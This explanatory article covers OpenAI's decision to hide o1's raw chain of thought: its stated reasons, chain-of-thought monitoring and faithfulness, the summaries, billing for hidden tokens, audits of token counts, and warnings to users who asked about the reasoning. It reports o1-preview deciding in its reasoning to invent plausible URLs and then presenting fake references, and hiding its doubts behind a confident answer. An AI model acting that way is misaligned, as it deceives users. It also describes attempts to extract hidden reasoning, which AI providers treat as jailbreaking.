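# OpenAI's decision to hide o1's raw chain of thought and the reaction to it

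## What OpenAI announced on 12 September 2024

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI began releasing o1, a series of large language models. Large language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Earlier chat models generally started their answer immediately, whereas the o1 models first write out their working, often at great length. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, and they call a model trained to produce it a reasoning model.

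OpenAI decided to show customers o1's answers but not its raw chain of thought. ChatGPT users received a short summary of the reasoning, written by a separate summarizer model. Developers building on o1 received none of the reasoning, although they paid for it by the token. OpenAI explained the decision in its launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), in two short paragraphs under the heading "Hiding the Chains of Thought". Much of the later argument depends on the exact wording of those paragraphs, which is hard to understand without some idea of where chains of thought came from.

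### From a prompting trick to a trained habit

Chain of thought started as a way of phrasing a question. In a talk on 3 October 2024 that shares its title with the launch post, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI researcher Giambattista Parascandolo showed some of his early experiments from 2021. He had given GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, a primary-school sum: a shop sells 29 bags of potatoes and then another 17 in the afternoon, each bag weighs 7 kilos, so how many kilos did it sell that day? GPT-3 answered 46, the number of bags. When he asked the same model to think about it first, it calculated 203 kilos for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and gave the correct total of 322. In another test, he asked how many objects were in a long list. GPT-3 answered 20 and assigned a probability of only 2% to the right answer, 14, but it answered correctly when he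 told it to go through the items step by step.

Parascandolo thought the trick worked for two reasons. A model that writes more before answering spends more computation on the problem, and the phrase "step by step" tends to occur near text in which people break problems down. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) traced the trick to a May 2022 paper, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, and described o1 as a specialized extension of that technique. In the older technique, the working was part of the reply, so users could read it and see where it went wrong.

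The reasoning that prompting drew out was unreliable and short, and there was little text from which a model could learn to do better, since people seldom write down their inner monologue. OpenAI's solution was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. In the launch post, OpenAI did not disclose how it scored the attempts, but it said the resulting model corrects its own mistakes, splits hard steps into easier ones and drops approaches that aren't working. Hunter Lightman, who worked on o1, recalled in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, that he became convinced the project would work when he read the chains of thought and saw the model stop to write that something was wrong and that it should take a step back.

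A model trained this way does not need the old instruction to "think step by step," and Hongyu Ren, another member of the team, advised against it in the October talk. The instruction may even make answers less accurate. When the blogger leehanchung (2024) asked o1 whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, it answered correctly about 80% of the time, but only 20% of the time when he added "think step by step." A single question proves little, but the result does suggest that the model had come to reason by itself, with less room for the user to direct it.

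OpenAI's benchmark results suggest that the chain of thought was a large part of what customers were paying for. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1-preview solved 44.6% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, solved 9.3% according to the appendix of the launch post, or 12% according to the main text. OpenAI also published a chart in which accuracy climbs steadily as the model spends more computation on its reasoning, with the computation plotted on a logarithmic scale.

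The launch post mixes results from different models. In September 2024 OpenAI released two of them, o1-preview and o1-mini. In the o1 system card, the accompanying safety report, OpenAI (2024) described o1-preview as the early version of o1 and o1-mini as a faster version that is particularly effective at coding. Many of the headline figures, including 74.4% on the same AIME test, belong to the full o1, which OpenAI did not release until December, when OpenAI (2024) updated the system card. The decision to hide the reasoning covered the whole series.

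### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Three words recur in the dispute, and people often use them as if they meant the same thing.

A chain of thought is legible if a person or another model can read and understand it. GPT-3's potato sum is legible. In the system card, OpenAI contrasted such text with a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The company's researchers had extracted only simple concepts from activations.

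A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Suppose GPT-3 had seen the potato puzzle during training, recalled the answer, 322, and then written out a multiplication and an addition to match. Every line would be clear and correct, but the text would be unfaithful because the answer came from memory.

A chain of thought is monitorable if readers can detect in it the behaviour they are looking for, even if it is not faithful in every detail. In an example from the system card, a user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked o1-preview for more references. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it could not retrieve actual URLs and so should format plausible ones. It then gave the user a dozen references that did not exist. Anyone reading the chain of thought would have caught the fabrication immediately, but a user who saw only the answer would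 have had to try the links.

### The passage, claim by claim

OpenAI began its explanation for hiding the reasoning by saying that a hidden chain of thought offers a unique opportunity for monitoring, because it allows the company to "read the mind" of the model. For example, OpenAI wrote, it could watch for signs that a model is manipulating its user. This idea appeals to anyone worried about AI systems that behave well on the surface for bad reasons, since an answer alone may reveal nothing about those reasons.

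The hope depends on the chain of thought being "faithful and legible", and OpenAI did not claim that it was. In the system card published the same day, OpenAI said it was an open question whether chains of thought accurately reflect a model's thinking, and that they might not be fully legible and faithful "in the future or even now". The launch post described monitoring as something the company "may wish" to do in the future, although the system card already described a first trial on synthetic prompts.

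OpenAI argued that for monitoring to work, the model must be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company cannot train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought. If developers penalize a model whenever it writes that it intends to flatter the user, they may end up with a model that flatters the user without writing that it intends to. A monitor would then find nothing, and the developers would be worse off than before.

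"Cannot" expresses a requirement, which leaves unclear what OpenAI did in training. Earlier in the same post, OpenAI wrote that it had found "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought" an effective way to teach the model human values. The two statements seem to conflict, but both could be true if OpenAI taught the model to reason about its safety rules without penalizing reasoning that broke them. That is a charitable reading, which OpenAI did not spell out.

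OpenAI also did not want to make "an unaligned chain of thought directly visible" to users. "Unaligned" here most naturally describes text that nobody has trained to follow the company's content rules, though not necessarily malicious text. Such text could contain what the final answer leaves out. Willison interpreted the safety reason similarly, as a wish to let the model reason about OpenAI's policies without exposing intermediate steps that might violate them.

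OpenAI's argument about monitoring supports leaving the chain of thought alone in training, but it doesn't by itself justify hiding it, since a company could publish the unaltered reasoning with a warning. To justify hiding it, OpenAI also needed the premise that users should not see unaligned text, which it asserted without defending.

The second paragraph begins with "Therefore" and then introduces considerations that the first had not mentioned. OpenAI said it had weighed several factors, "including" user experience, competitive advantage, and keeping the option of monitoring the reasoning. It did not rank them or say whether there were others.

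OpenAI gave no explanation for citing user experience or competitive advantage. It may have thought that pages of false starts would make poor reading, but a button to expand the text would have solved that. Willison interpreted competitive advantage as a wish to stop rivals from training their models on reasoning OpenAI had invested in, which is the obvious reading. He counted safety and competition as the two key reasons in the passage and left out user experience.

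The third factor, the option of monitoring the chain of thought, is the most puzzling, because OpenAI can read the reasoning whether or not its customers can. The most likely explanation is that publishing the raw text would put pressure on OpenAI to change it. If millions of people saw the text, some of it would embarrass the company, which would then be tempted to train the embarrassing parts away. The first paragraph rules out that kind of training. This explanation would make the argument consistent, but OpenAI did not state it.

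At the end of the passage, OpenAI acknowledged that the decision "has disadvantages", without naming any. It said it would strive to partly make up for them by teaching the model to reproduce any useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer, and it also promised the summary. These measures may be enough for someone who wants the solution to a problem, but they are much less helpful for checking how the model reached it, because "useful ideas" would hardly include the model's private note that it was about to invent a link.

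The decision seems to have caused little trouble inside OpenAI. When an interviewer from Sequoia Capital asked whether it had been contentious, Noam Brown of the o1 team said that he didn't think so. He compared it with the decision not to share a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. He said there were "a lot of risks" in sharing the thinking process but did not list them. Companies guard weights for commercial reasons as well as for safety, and the comparison treats the reasoning as part of the product's internal workings. A customer who has paid for the reasoning tokens might regard them as part of the output. Anthropic had already been hiding some of its model's working for some months, using a special tag to generate thinking tokens that users did not see, though OpenAI took the practice much further, according to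 *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Who could observe the model thinking

In the safety section, shortly before the passage on hiding the chain of thought, OpenAI listed two ways chains of thought advance safety and alignment. The first is that "it enables us to observe the model thinking in a legible way".

"Us" must mean OpenAI and anyone to whom it chooses to grant access, because OpenAI says a few lines later that users will not see the text. Taken alone, the sentence could refer to people in general. The researchers' own remarks fit the narrower reading, since they describe looking at chains of thought that customers could not see. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that the chains are "human interpretable, and so we can look at them", and in the October talk one of the speakers described how astounding it was to look at a chain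 of thought and recognize his own inner monologue.

The two passages are consistent once it is clear that the pronoun refers to OpenAI. The safety benefit OpenAI described may be real, but it is a benefit to the company's own oversight of its models. Outsiders had to take the company's word that the oversight took place and rely on its account of what the company found.

OpenAI made one exception in the launch post, which included sample chains of thought from o1-preview. Ahmed El-Kishky of the o1 team went through several in the October talk. In the longest, the model receives a string of nonsense letters that decodes to "think step by step" and has to decode a second string by the same method. It counts letters, considers anagrams, tries and discards simple substitutions, and then works out that each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet. The hidden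 message is that there are three Rs in "strawberry". Another sample shows the model planning a short program that transposes a matrix. In a third, the model responds to a request for a historical essay on making poisons from household materials, working through OpenAI's policy on disallowed content before deciding what to write.

The samples let anyone see that the raw text was ordinary, rambling English. leehanchung, who took the samples to be complete, concluded from them that o1 reasoned in a single forward sequence, with no separate search procedure. He cautioned that this might be an artefact of what OpenAI had chosen to disclose. The same caution applies to any use of the samples, because OpenAI picked them, presumably after reading them. Customers could not see the reasoning behind the answers to their own questions, and nobody had checked beforehand that this reasoning would look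 good.

### The question session

On 13 September, the day after the launch, the o1 team spent an hour answering developers' questions on Twitter. AI News' *Learnings from o1 AMA* (2024), a digest of those two days, recorded Reddit users calling OpenAI "ClosedAI" over the hidden reasoning.

The most useful account of the session is a summary by Tibor Blaho, an engineer who builds tools for ChatGPT. AI News recommended it as the best available. It is second-hand and condensed, so it is a guide to the substance of the team's replies, not their wording. The summary has some corroboration on at least one point, because leehanchung also reported a researcher saying in the session that o1 is a single model and not a system of several parts.

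According to Blaho, the team said it had no plans to reveal the chain-of-thought tokens, either to developers or in ChatGPT. This was firmer than the launch post, where OpenAI had announced the decision without saying how long it would last. By contrast, the team told developers to expect web browsing, function calling, longer inputs and fine-tuning, and said users might one day be able to control how long the model thinks. It was also considering giving developers some indication of reasoning progress.

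In another reply that Blaho recorded, the team offered no guarantee that the summaries ChatGPT users would see instead of the raw chain of thought were faithful to the actual reasoning.

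## What users and developers received in place of the raw reasoning

In September 2024, ChatGPT subscribers using o1-preview received a summary of the model's reasoning along with its answer. Developers received the answer and a count of the reasoning tokens, which they were billed for, but no summary.

### One request, from prompt to answer

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the guide that accompanied the launch, explained how a model handles a request sent through the API, the interface through which software sends prompts to a model. In its first example, a developer asks o1-preview to write a short program that transposes a matrix. The model generates reasoning tokens, in which it breaks the prompt down and considers several approaches, and then generates the answer as ordinary text. OpenAI warned that this could take from a few seconds to several minutes. Willison noted that the API could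 not yet stream text as the model wrote it, so the developer's software had to wait for the whole reply.

The reply contained the answer and a short usage record. The guide's example record lists 400 tokens for the prompt and 600 for the completion (everything the model wrote), including 500 reasoning tokens. A developer could tell from this that the model had written 500 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer, but not what the reasoning contained.

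During the test period, the API also did not return log probabilities, which might have offered another clue to the reasoning. They indicate the probability a model assigned to each token it wrote. Parascandolo's 2% for GPT-3's counting puzzle was a figure of this kind. OpenAI listed the lack of log probabilities among several restrictions of the test version and did not connect it with hiding the reasoning.

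ChatGPT users saw more. In one early example that Willison collected, Matthew Berman asked how many words the model's response would contain. The model thought for ten seconds, displayed five steps, and correctly answered, "There are seven words in this sentence." Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor with early access, gave it a crossword, and the display included a note, beginning "I noticed a mismatch," about possibly using "CONS" instead of "LIES" for 1 Across. A separate summarizer had written these lines, but a user could easily have mistaken them for the chain of thought itself.

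### What remained on the next turn

After o1-preview answered, the system discarded its reasoning. If the conversation continued, the next request included the earlier questions and answers but not the reasoning.

Developers soon asked how this would affect long conversations. In the OpenAI forum thread *How does multi-turn conversation work in the o1-preview Chat Completion API?*, a developer posting as jarrelscy1 asked whether the model would become less accurate or spend tokens thinking through the same problem again. One member replied that developers had to accept it, since they could pass back only the final answer. Another saw no problem and said he would not want to store the reasoning tokens even if he had them.

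That second reply is fair for many applications, because a good answer usually contains what the next step needs. The loss matters when someone asks the model about its earlier thinking. OpenAI's September system card shows why with an example that prints parts of the reasoning beside the answer. A user asked o1-preview for a word that fitted six obscure hints. The model settled on "Magic" in its chain of thought, wrote that it could not be sure, considered advising the user to check the sources, and then suggested "Battle" and "Hope" as alternatives. Its answer stated that "Magic" fitted all the hints and began listing reasons.

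If the user had then asked how confident the model had been, it would have had only the question and its own assured answer to go on, with no record of its doubts. It would have had to guess, and the assured answer would have pushed it toward overstating its confidence. A model without a record of its reasoning may give a false account of it without intending to deceive.

A developer who wanted an explanation therefore did better to request it along with the answer, while the reasoning was still in the model's context. OpenAI's promise to have the model repeat useful ideas in its answer also depended on the reasoning still being in context. Yet the guide told developers that prompts such as "explain your reasoning" were unnecessary because the models reasoned internally. This advice is sensible for getting a correct answer, but a developer might also want to read the explanation.

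The guide described the API, and ChatGPT may have worked differently. The forum member who told jarrelscy1 to accept the limit implied that ChatGPT kept some earlier reasoning at the time, but offered no evidence. OpenAI kept the same API default in its next generation of models. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, an OpenAI guide covering o3 and o4-mini, again described discarding the reasoning after each turn, although by then the company also offered developers an encrypted form of the text to pass back.

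### The summarizer and its safety tests

OpenAI treated the summary as another place where harmful text could appear. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to make a poison, but the summary shown with the refusal might list the ingredients. OpenAI reported in the September system card that it had trained the summarizer to avoid producing disallowed content and then tested the result.

OpenAI tested o1-preview's summaries using prompts from its standard refusal evaluation, which includes requests for hateful text and criminal advice. In 0.06% of completions, the summary contained disallowed content but the answer did not. OpenAI also looked for summaries that improperly repeated training data and found none.

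The 0.06% figure counts only completions in which the summary contained disallowed content and the answer did not, so it is not the overall rate of disallowed content in summaries. The prompts were also fairly easy. On this standard set, o1-preview avoided unsafe answers 99.5% of the time, compared with 93.4% on a harder set elsewhere in the system card. OpenAI reported no test of the summaries on the harder set.

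OpenAI interpreted the 0.06% as cases in which the summarizer had introduced harmful content. However, it had compared each summary with the answer, and the summarizer could have been repeating harmful material from the raw chain of thought. OpenAI needed to compare the summaries with the raw chain of thought to tell which had happened. It could then also have reported how often the raw text contained disallowed content. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the summarizer removed much disallowed content or had very little to remove.

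Neither test measured the summaries' accuracy. A summarizer that wrote "Thinking about the problem" every time would have passed both with a perfect score. One that wrote more detailed summaries could have passed while omitting the step the answer depended on, or while describing a check the model never made. The o1 team had already declined to guarantee that the summaries were faithful, according to Blaho's notes on the question session, and OpenAI published no measurement of their faithfulness.

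The safety training may even have made the summaries less accurate. If much of the raw reasoning is about something disallowed, an accurate summary has to mention it, at least in general terms. A summarizer trained to avoid such material may well leave it out entirely, and the summary would then omit what a worried user would most want to know about.

When OpenAI released the full o1 in December, it kept the same summarizer and treated the o1-preview results as a sufficient indication of the risks. The full o1 also accepted images, but OpenAI did not generate summaries for requests that included them, so those users received only an answer.

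### How far a summary can depart from the reasoning

In the "Magic" example, OpenAI printed the chain of thought and the answer but not the summary, so readers can't tell whether a ChatGPT user would have seen any hint of the model's doubts. Checking a summary requires the raw text, and OpenAI, which holds that text, has little reason to publish an unflattering comparison.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared the summaries that Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, displays for its Claude models with hidden reasoning that the researchers had recovered. On a set of competitive-programming problems, the summaries were a small fraction of the length of the reasoning. The paper estimated that the recovered text contained about five times as much reasoning as the summaries.

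Summaries are meant to be shorter, so the ratio alone doesn't show a fault. The same researchers also examined content, using problems from the 2025 AIME, a later edition of the exam on which OpenAI had tested o1. They kept only traces whose recovered length was within 5% of the length reported by the API, which reduced the risk of mistaking a gap in the recovered text for an error in the summary. A language model flagged possible discrepancies, and the researchers checked every pair of summary and reasoning by hand. In 9 of 18 traces from Claude Opus, the answer appeared in the hidden reasoning before its derivation.

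A model might settle on an answer before working through the steps for innocent reasons. It may have made a good guess and then checked it, as mathematicians often do, or it may have recalled the answer, as in the unfaithful potato sum. The order still matters to anyone trying to judge how the model reached its result. A summary that puts the steps first and the answer last makes it look as if the model deduced an answer that it had guessed or recalled.

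The researchers thought the discrepancies were consistent with a weaker model summarizing a stronger one's work. That arrangement is plausible because it would save money, but a weaker model may misstate reasoning that is hard to follow. Eighteen traces from one developer's model cannot establish an error rate for o1's summaries in 2024, particularly since OpenAI did not identify the model that wrote those summaries. But they are a reason not to assume that a fluent summary preserves the structure of the reasoning.

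### Reports of o1 "thinking" in Chinese

In January 2025, users reported that o1 sometimes switched to Chinese partway through a problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* (2025) relayed a report from the technology news site TechCrunch. People soon offered several explanations.

Ted Xiao, in a post reproduced by TechSpot, pointed to the outside data-labelling services that AI companies use to obtain PhD-level reasoning data. If many of the people writing that data worked in Chinese, the model might have learned to reason in Chinese from them. Others suggested that o1 used whichever language was most efficient for the task. One commentator quoted on Slashdot preferred doing maths in Chinese because each digit is a single syllable. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, thought the model did not distinguish between languages at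 all, saying "It's all just text to it".

Each explanation implies a different pattern of switching. If the labelling data caused it, the switching should cluster around the kinds of expert problem that the contractors wrote. If the model switched for efficiency, it should do so often in arithmetic and rarely in, say, questions about English law. If the model did not distinguish between languages, several might turn up, perhaps in the middle of a sentence. With a few thousand raw chains of thought, a graduate student could have begun to test these explanations.

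Nobody outside OpenAI had o1's raw chains of thought. ChatGPT users had summaries, and a Chinese phrase in a summary could have come from either the reasoning or the summarizer. An English summary did not show that the reasoning was in English, since the summarizer might have translated it from Chinese. Users therefore could not tell how often the model itself changed language, even if they counted the incidents they saw.

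OpenAI did not immediately explain the behavior when Gizmodo asked about the reports. Luca Soldaini, a research scientist at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, told TechCrunch that an observation of this type was "impossible to back up due to how opaque these models are". Soldaini was arguing for openness about how companies build AI systems generally, and publishing the reasoning would have met only part of that demand. Raw text could show when o1 switched languages, but testing Xiao's theory would also require information about the training data. Outsiders could still only guess at the cause, even though the switching was harmless and OpenAI had no evident safety reason to avoid the question.

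### Willison's objection

Willison, who builds software on language models, objected on the day of the launch. He wrote that "interpretability and transparency are everything" to him, and that running a complex prompt while OpenAI hid key details of how the model evaluated it felt like "a big step backwards".

His practical complaint was that hiding the reasoning made prompts harder to debug. When a conventional program fails, its developer can step through it and find the faulty line. Chain-of-thought prompting had given developers a rough equivalent, because they could read the model's working. With o1, a developer saw a wrong answer and the number of tokens used to produce it. The developer could change the prompt and try again, but could not see which part had caused the trouble.

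Many applications look up relevant documents and add them to the prompt, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. OpenAI's guide told developers to include only the most relevant material, because too much could lead o1 to overcomplicate its response. Willison remarked that this reversed the usual advice to include as many potentially relevant documents as possible. To follow the new advice, developers had to find out which documents were distracting the model, and the natural place to look was the chain of thought, which OpenAI had hidden.

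Developers could still test prompts by removing one document at a time and comparing the answers, though every trial cost money. Some had no interest in the reasoning anyway. OpenAI at first limited API access to accounts that had spent at least $1,000, so the developers who couldn't see the reasoning were among its more committed customers.

### What the hidden tokens cost

OpenAI's *o1 Preview* page lists prices of $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output. For a reply with 500 visible tokens and 4,500 hidden ones, the output charge is therefore 30 cents, of which 27 cents is for text the customer never sees. In this example, the customer pays the equivalent of $600 per million visible tokens.

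Hidden reasoning made up nearly nine tenths of the output tokens in two reported API calls. A usage record that a developer posted in *How to correct compute the cost of an o1 model API call?* shows 2,535 output tokens from o1-preview, 2,241 of them for reasoning. At the listed prices, the output cost about 15.2 cents, including 13.4 cents for the reasoning. The sample call in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) had 2,624 reasoning tokens and 326 answer tokens.

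The charge for hidden reasoning surprised some customers. In the forum thread *Am I begin overcharged for o1-mini?*, a developer described asking o1-mini to check a set of calculations and receiving ten short lines, each marked "correct". OpenAI's tokenizer, the tool that splits text into tokens, counted 170 tokens in the answer, but the usage record showed 2,044. Other forum members explained that 1,856 of these were reasoning tokens and that OpenAI's documentation disclosed the charge. The developer agreed that it made sense to pay for the model's internal work, but thought OpenAI should say so "in HUGE fonts".

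Subtracting the reasoning tokens leaves 188 for the answer, 18 more than the developer had counted. Hidden formatting or a copying error might explain this small gap. The developer could find it because the answer was visible, but had no similar way to check the 1,856 reasoning tokens.

Customers could also pay for a request and receive no answer. Output limits on earlier models applied only to text the customer would receive, but o1's limit also covered its reasoning, so the model could reach the limit before writing any visible text. OpenAI warned about this in the guide and recommended reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first experimenting. At the listed price, those tokens cost $1.50. A request that reached o1-preview's maximum of 32,768 tokens without producing an answer would have cost about $1.97, plus the charge for the prompt.

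Langfuse (2024), which makes a tool for tracking spending on AI, announced support for o1 on 13 September, the day after the launch. It warned that it could not infer the cost of using these models from the input and output text, because it could not see the reasoning tokens, so it needed the token count that OpenAI reported. Reasoning tokens are still invisible through the API and still billable for later models, according to a 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5.

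### Auditing the count

A provider that bills for unseen text could overstate the amount. In the 30-cent example, a 10% overcount would add 2.7 cents, which no customer would notice on a single request, but it would add $27,000 over a million such requests.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) introduced the term "token inflation" for increasing the number of hidden tokens to raise the bill, without necessarily improving the answer. A provider could simply report more tokens than the model generated. It could also have the model generate cheap filler, so that the count would be accurate but the customer would still pay for useless tokens. According to the paper, publishing the reasoning would make filler easier to spot but would not by itself prevent inflation. The paper argued that an audit should test whether the count is reasonable for the question and answer, and whether the hidden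 tokens contributed to the result, without requiring access to the full reasoning.

Researchers have tried to build audits that meet these conditions. *CoIn* (2025) proposes a scheme in which the provider gives a trusted third party numerical fingerprints of the hidden tokens. The fingerprints form a hash tree, a structure in which altering any part changes the value at the top, so the provider cannot revise the record later without detection. The auditor also checks whether the hidden content is relevant, to catch filler. In experiments, the scheme's best success rate at detecting inflated token counts was 94.7%. OpenAI would have to cooperate for it to work on o1.

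*Predictive Auditing* proposes PALACE, a method that estimates the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the final answer. If the provider reports far more tokens than the estimate, the auditor flags the bill. But reasoning varies greatly in length. OpenAI says o1 might use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and a one-word answer may follow either a lucky first attempt or a long series of failures. An auditor therefore has to allow a wide margin, and a dishonest provider could overstate its token count within that margin without being flagged.

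In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three audits, including CoIn and PALACE, and found that inflated token counts could pass all of them because the audits relied on evidence the provider controlled. In the most permissive setting, the inflation averaged 1,469%.

This research examines how a provider could overcharge without being caught, and contains no evidence that OpenAI padded its bills for o1. The most specific allegation of overcharging came from a customer in July 2026. Ben_B (2026), in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, described a project in which language models play chess against each other. Each request asks for a single move, so the visible answer is only about four tokens long and any excess is easy to see. In the worst case, a request to GPT-5.6 produced a four-character move and a reported 21,064 reasoning tokens, but the usage record listed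 466,818 output tokens in total. Ben_B calculated that about $320 of charges over two days should have been about $36. Another user reported a similar mismatch on a request that had returned no answer.

Ben_B also claimed that OpenAI had been billing o1 at about twice the correct amount, but the evidence for this is weaker. The stored sample contained 80 calls to o1, and the monthly totals in the post do not match its stated ratios. The post lists 778,989 tokens billed and 335,944 counted for o1, which is a ratio of 2.3, but it gives the ratio as 2.01. The totals for o4-mini, which Ben_B presented as an example of correct billing, give 1.3 instead of the stated 1.01. These inconsistencies do not account for the GPT-5.6 records, but they are a reason to treat the o1 claim with caution. An OpenAI employee asked for details of the requests and passed the case to a specialist support team, without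 confirming an error.

Ben_B could spot the problem because two of OpenAI's figures for the same request disagreed. If the reasoning token count had been too high and the total had matched it, the record would have looked normal.

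## Warnings to users who asked about the hidden reasoning

Several ChatGPT users who tried to find out more about o1's reasoning than the summary showed received warnings from OpenAI, and by the day after the launch they were posting about them on X. On 13 September 2024 a user called thebes said she had received a warning email after using the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt, as PC Gamer reported in *Please halt this activity*. Lodhi's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* collected similar posts, including one from Marco Figueroa, who managed a bug bounty programme at Mozilla, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws.

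The technology news site Ars Technica wrote about the posts. PC Gamer, Lodhi, and Landymore in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* all relied on its article, so they are not independent accounts. On 19 September the Center for AI Policy, an American group campaigning for AI legislation, published a critical response based on the same reporting. None of the four later pieces contains a statement from OpenAI about the emails, and all four took the company's reasons from its launch post.

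### The wording of the email

The wording of the email is the best-documented part of the episode because recipients posted screenshots. According to Landymore, OpenAI told users that it had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards". It asked them to "halt this activity" and make sure they were following its Terms of Use and Usage Policies. It warned that they could lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", which Lodhi identified as OpenAI's internal name for o1, if they committed further violations.

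The quoted warning threatened users with losing access to the new model but not to the rest of ChatGPT, although headlines described it as a threat to ban them. The passages quoted in the press did not identify the offending prompt or the safeguard the user had supposedly tried to circumvent. Recipients had to guess both, and much of what people believed about the rule came from those guesses.

### What set off the warnings

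Lukas Bogacz, like thebes, blamed the phrase "reasoning trace". Dyusha Gritsevskiy blamed "internal reasoning", and Landymore noted that other users thought the word "reasoning" was enough to trigger a warning. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, received a policy warning in the chat window even though he had told the model *not* to tell him anything about its reasoning trace.

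Goodside's case shows that the system could flag a prompt that was plainly not a request for the hidden text. PC Gamer called it "pretty concrete evidence" that OpenAI had banned certain phrases regardless of context, but the case does not establish that. A model trained to recognize requests for the reasoning might have made the same mistake, because Goodside's instruction used mostly the same words as such requests.

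In the thread *New reasoning models*, members of OpenAI's developer forum proposed two explanations for the rejections. A separate moderation system might be scanning prompts for signs that the user wanted the reasoning, or o1 itself might be checking requests against OpenAI's policies and refusing them. In informal tests, one member showed that GPT-4o accepted a question about its thought process similar to those o1 rejected. Another reported that he asked o1 through the API how it reasoned and repeatedly got the rejection message, however he phrased the question. Questions about reasoning therefore probably did trigger rejections on the new models, but these tests can't establish which words led to a warning email.

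A later forum thread, *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy*, shows how easily users could misidentify the trigger. A developer had copied a sample prompt from OpenAI's own prompting guide, which told the model where to "supply your reasoning", and o1-mini rejected it. Another member blamed that phrase and said OpenAI had built the error message to protect its trade secret, but the same prompt worked when he ran it through o1-mini in ChatGPT. Users in the thread also reported rejections of prompts as short as "hello", and one found that a newly registered account worked normally. Something about the account seems to have caused the rejections in those cases.

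In the chat window, OpenAI told users only that it had flagged their request as potentially violating its usage policy, which made it harder to guess what had triggered the warning. One user received this message during a conversation about music theory, after pasting in a large block of C++ code. Another, in *How to repot false flags of violating usage policy?*, received it for ordinary Python code that GPT-4o accepted. Users who saw the same message after mentioning the model's reasoning would naturally assume that the mention had triggered it, but they might have been wrong.

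### Whether OpenAI banned anyone

The September press reports describe warnings, but none confirms that a user lost access to o1 for asking about its reasoning. Figueroa wrote that he was now "on the get banned list", expressing a fear that he would be banned. A member of the *New reasoning models* thread wrote that OpenAI staff had "unbanned" him after looking at his conversation. He suspected that the system had misread language about hunting as aggressive, so even if his account is accurate, it is not evidence of a ban for asking about reasoning.

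Some developers later reported losing their API accounts. One wrote in the thread about flagged prompts that after he resent rejected requests to o1-mini several times, OpenAI disabled his API service and emailed him that he or his organization had violated its policies. Another, posting as mustafaakben, said that OpenAI had deactivated his account shortly after he started using the o1 models. He later told the thread that it took weeks to get the account back.

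Mustafaakben suggested a possible cause but offered no evidence for it. If a user asked o1 to summarize a newspaper article, he said, the model's hidden reasoning might discuss whether a summary would infringe copyright, and an automated system might treat that passage as a sign of a violation. Customers would then be penalized for text they had neither written nor read. Overall, the developers' reports are better evidence that OpenAI suspended accounts than of why it did so.

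The suspensions were especially worrying for companies that had built products on the API, because their prompts often came from customers. One developer asked whether a single malicious customer could cause OpenAI to suspend the whole company's account. A company could screen prompts before sending them, but it would need to know what OpenAI prohibited to do that well. One user ran his rejected prompts through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none of them.

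Appeals had mixed results. In the September thread, forum members directed one another to the chat window on OpenAI's help site, and one user reported that a mistaken flag seemed to have disappeared the day after he wrote in. The developers who had lost API accounts described days of silence followed by canned replies. OpenAI's current help page, *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, describes a warning as a notice, not an immediate suspension. It tells users to appeal through the link in the email, or through an online form if they can't open the email, and to include any relevant context, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know which prompt caused the warning.

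### Asking about reasoning as an attack on a safeguard

OpenAI had a coherent reason for treating the hiding of the raw reasoning as a safeguard. The raw text might contain material that the company tried to keep out of answers and summaries, so anyone who obtained it would bypass those protections. On this view, hiding the reasoning works like a content filter, and tricking the model into revealing it counts as jailbreaking, which means using prompts designed to make a model break its rules.

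The strength of this argument depends on how much harmful material the raw text contained, and OpenAI never published that figure for o1. The company also had a commercial reason to guard the text, which was a trade secret. But most recipients of the email would have taken "safeguard" to mean a rule against helping people build weapons or commit fraud, not a measure to protect a trade secret.

Even if the raw chain of thought was dangerous, asking about it is different from obtaining it. A user who asks o1 how it reached an answer may only want an explanation, which the model could give without reproducing that text. If OpenAI did not want the model to answer, a refusal would have kept the text hidden, but the warning email also penalized users for asking.

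One argument for such a penalty is that, without it, a determined user can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. OpenAI also can't tell from a single prompt whether the person is curious or working for a competitor. Jacob Fox, who wrote the PC Gamer article and had worked on training such models, supposed that from OpenAI's perspective it was "better to be safe than sorry". This reasoning justifies acting against people who try repeatedly, but it only weakly justifies warning someone over a single phrase. It can't justify warning Goodside, who had asked the model not to reveal its reasoning.

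The Center for AI Policy accepted in *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness* (2024) that hiding the reasoning by default was defensible, since some users might find the uncensored text disturbing. But it argued that users who asked directly about the model's thoughts should be responsible for what they saw, and that OpenAI might at most warn them about the content and have them sign a waiver.

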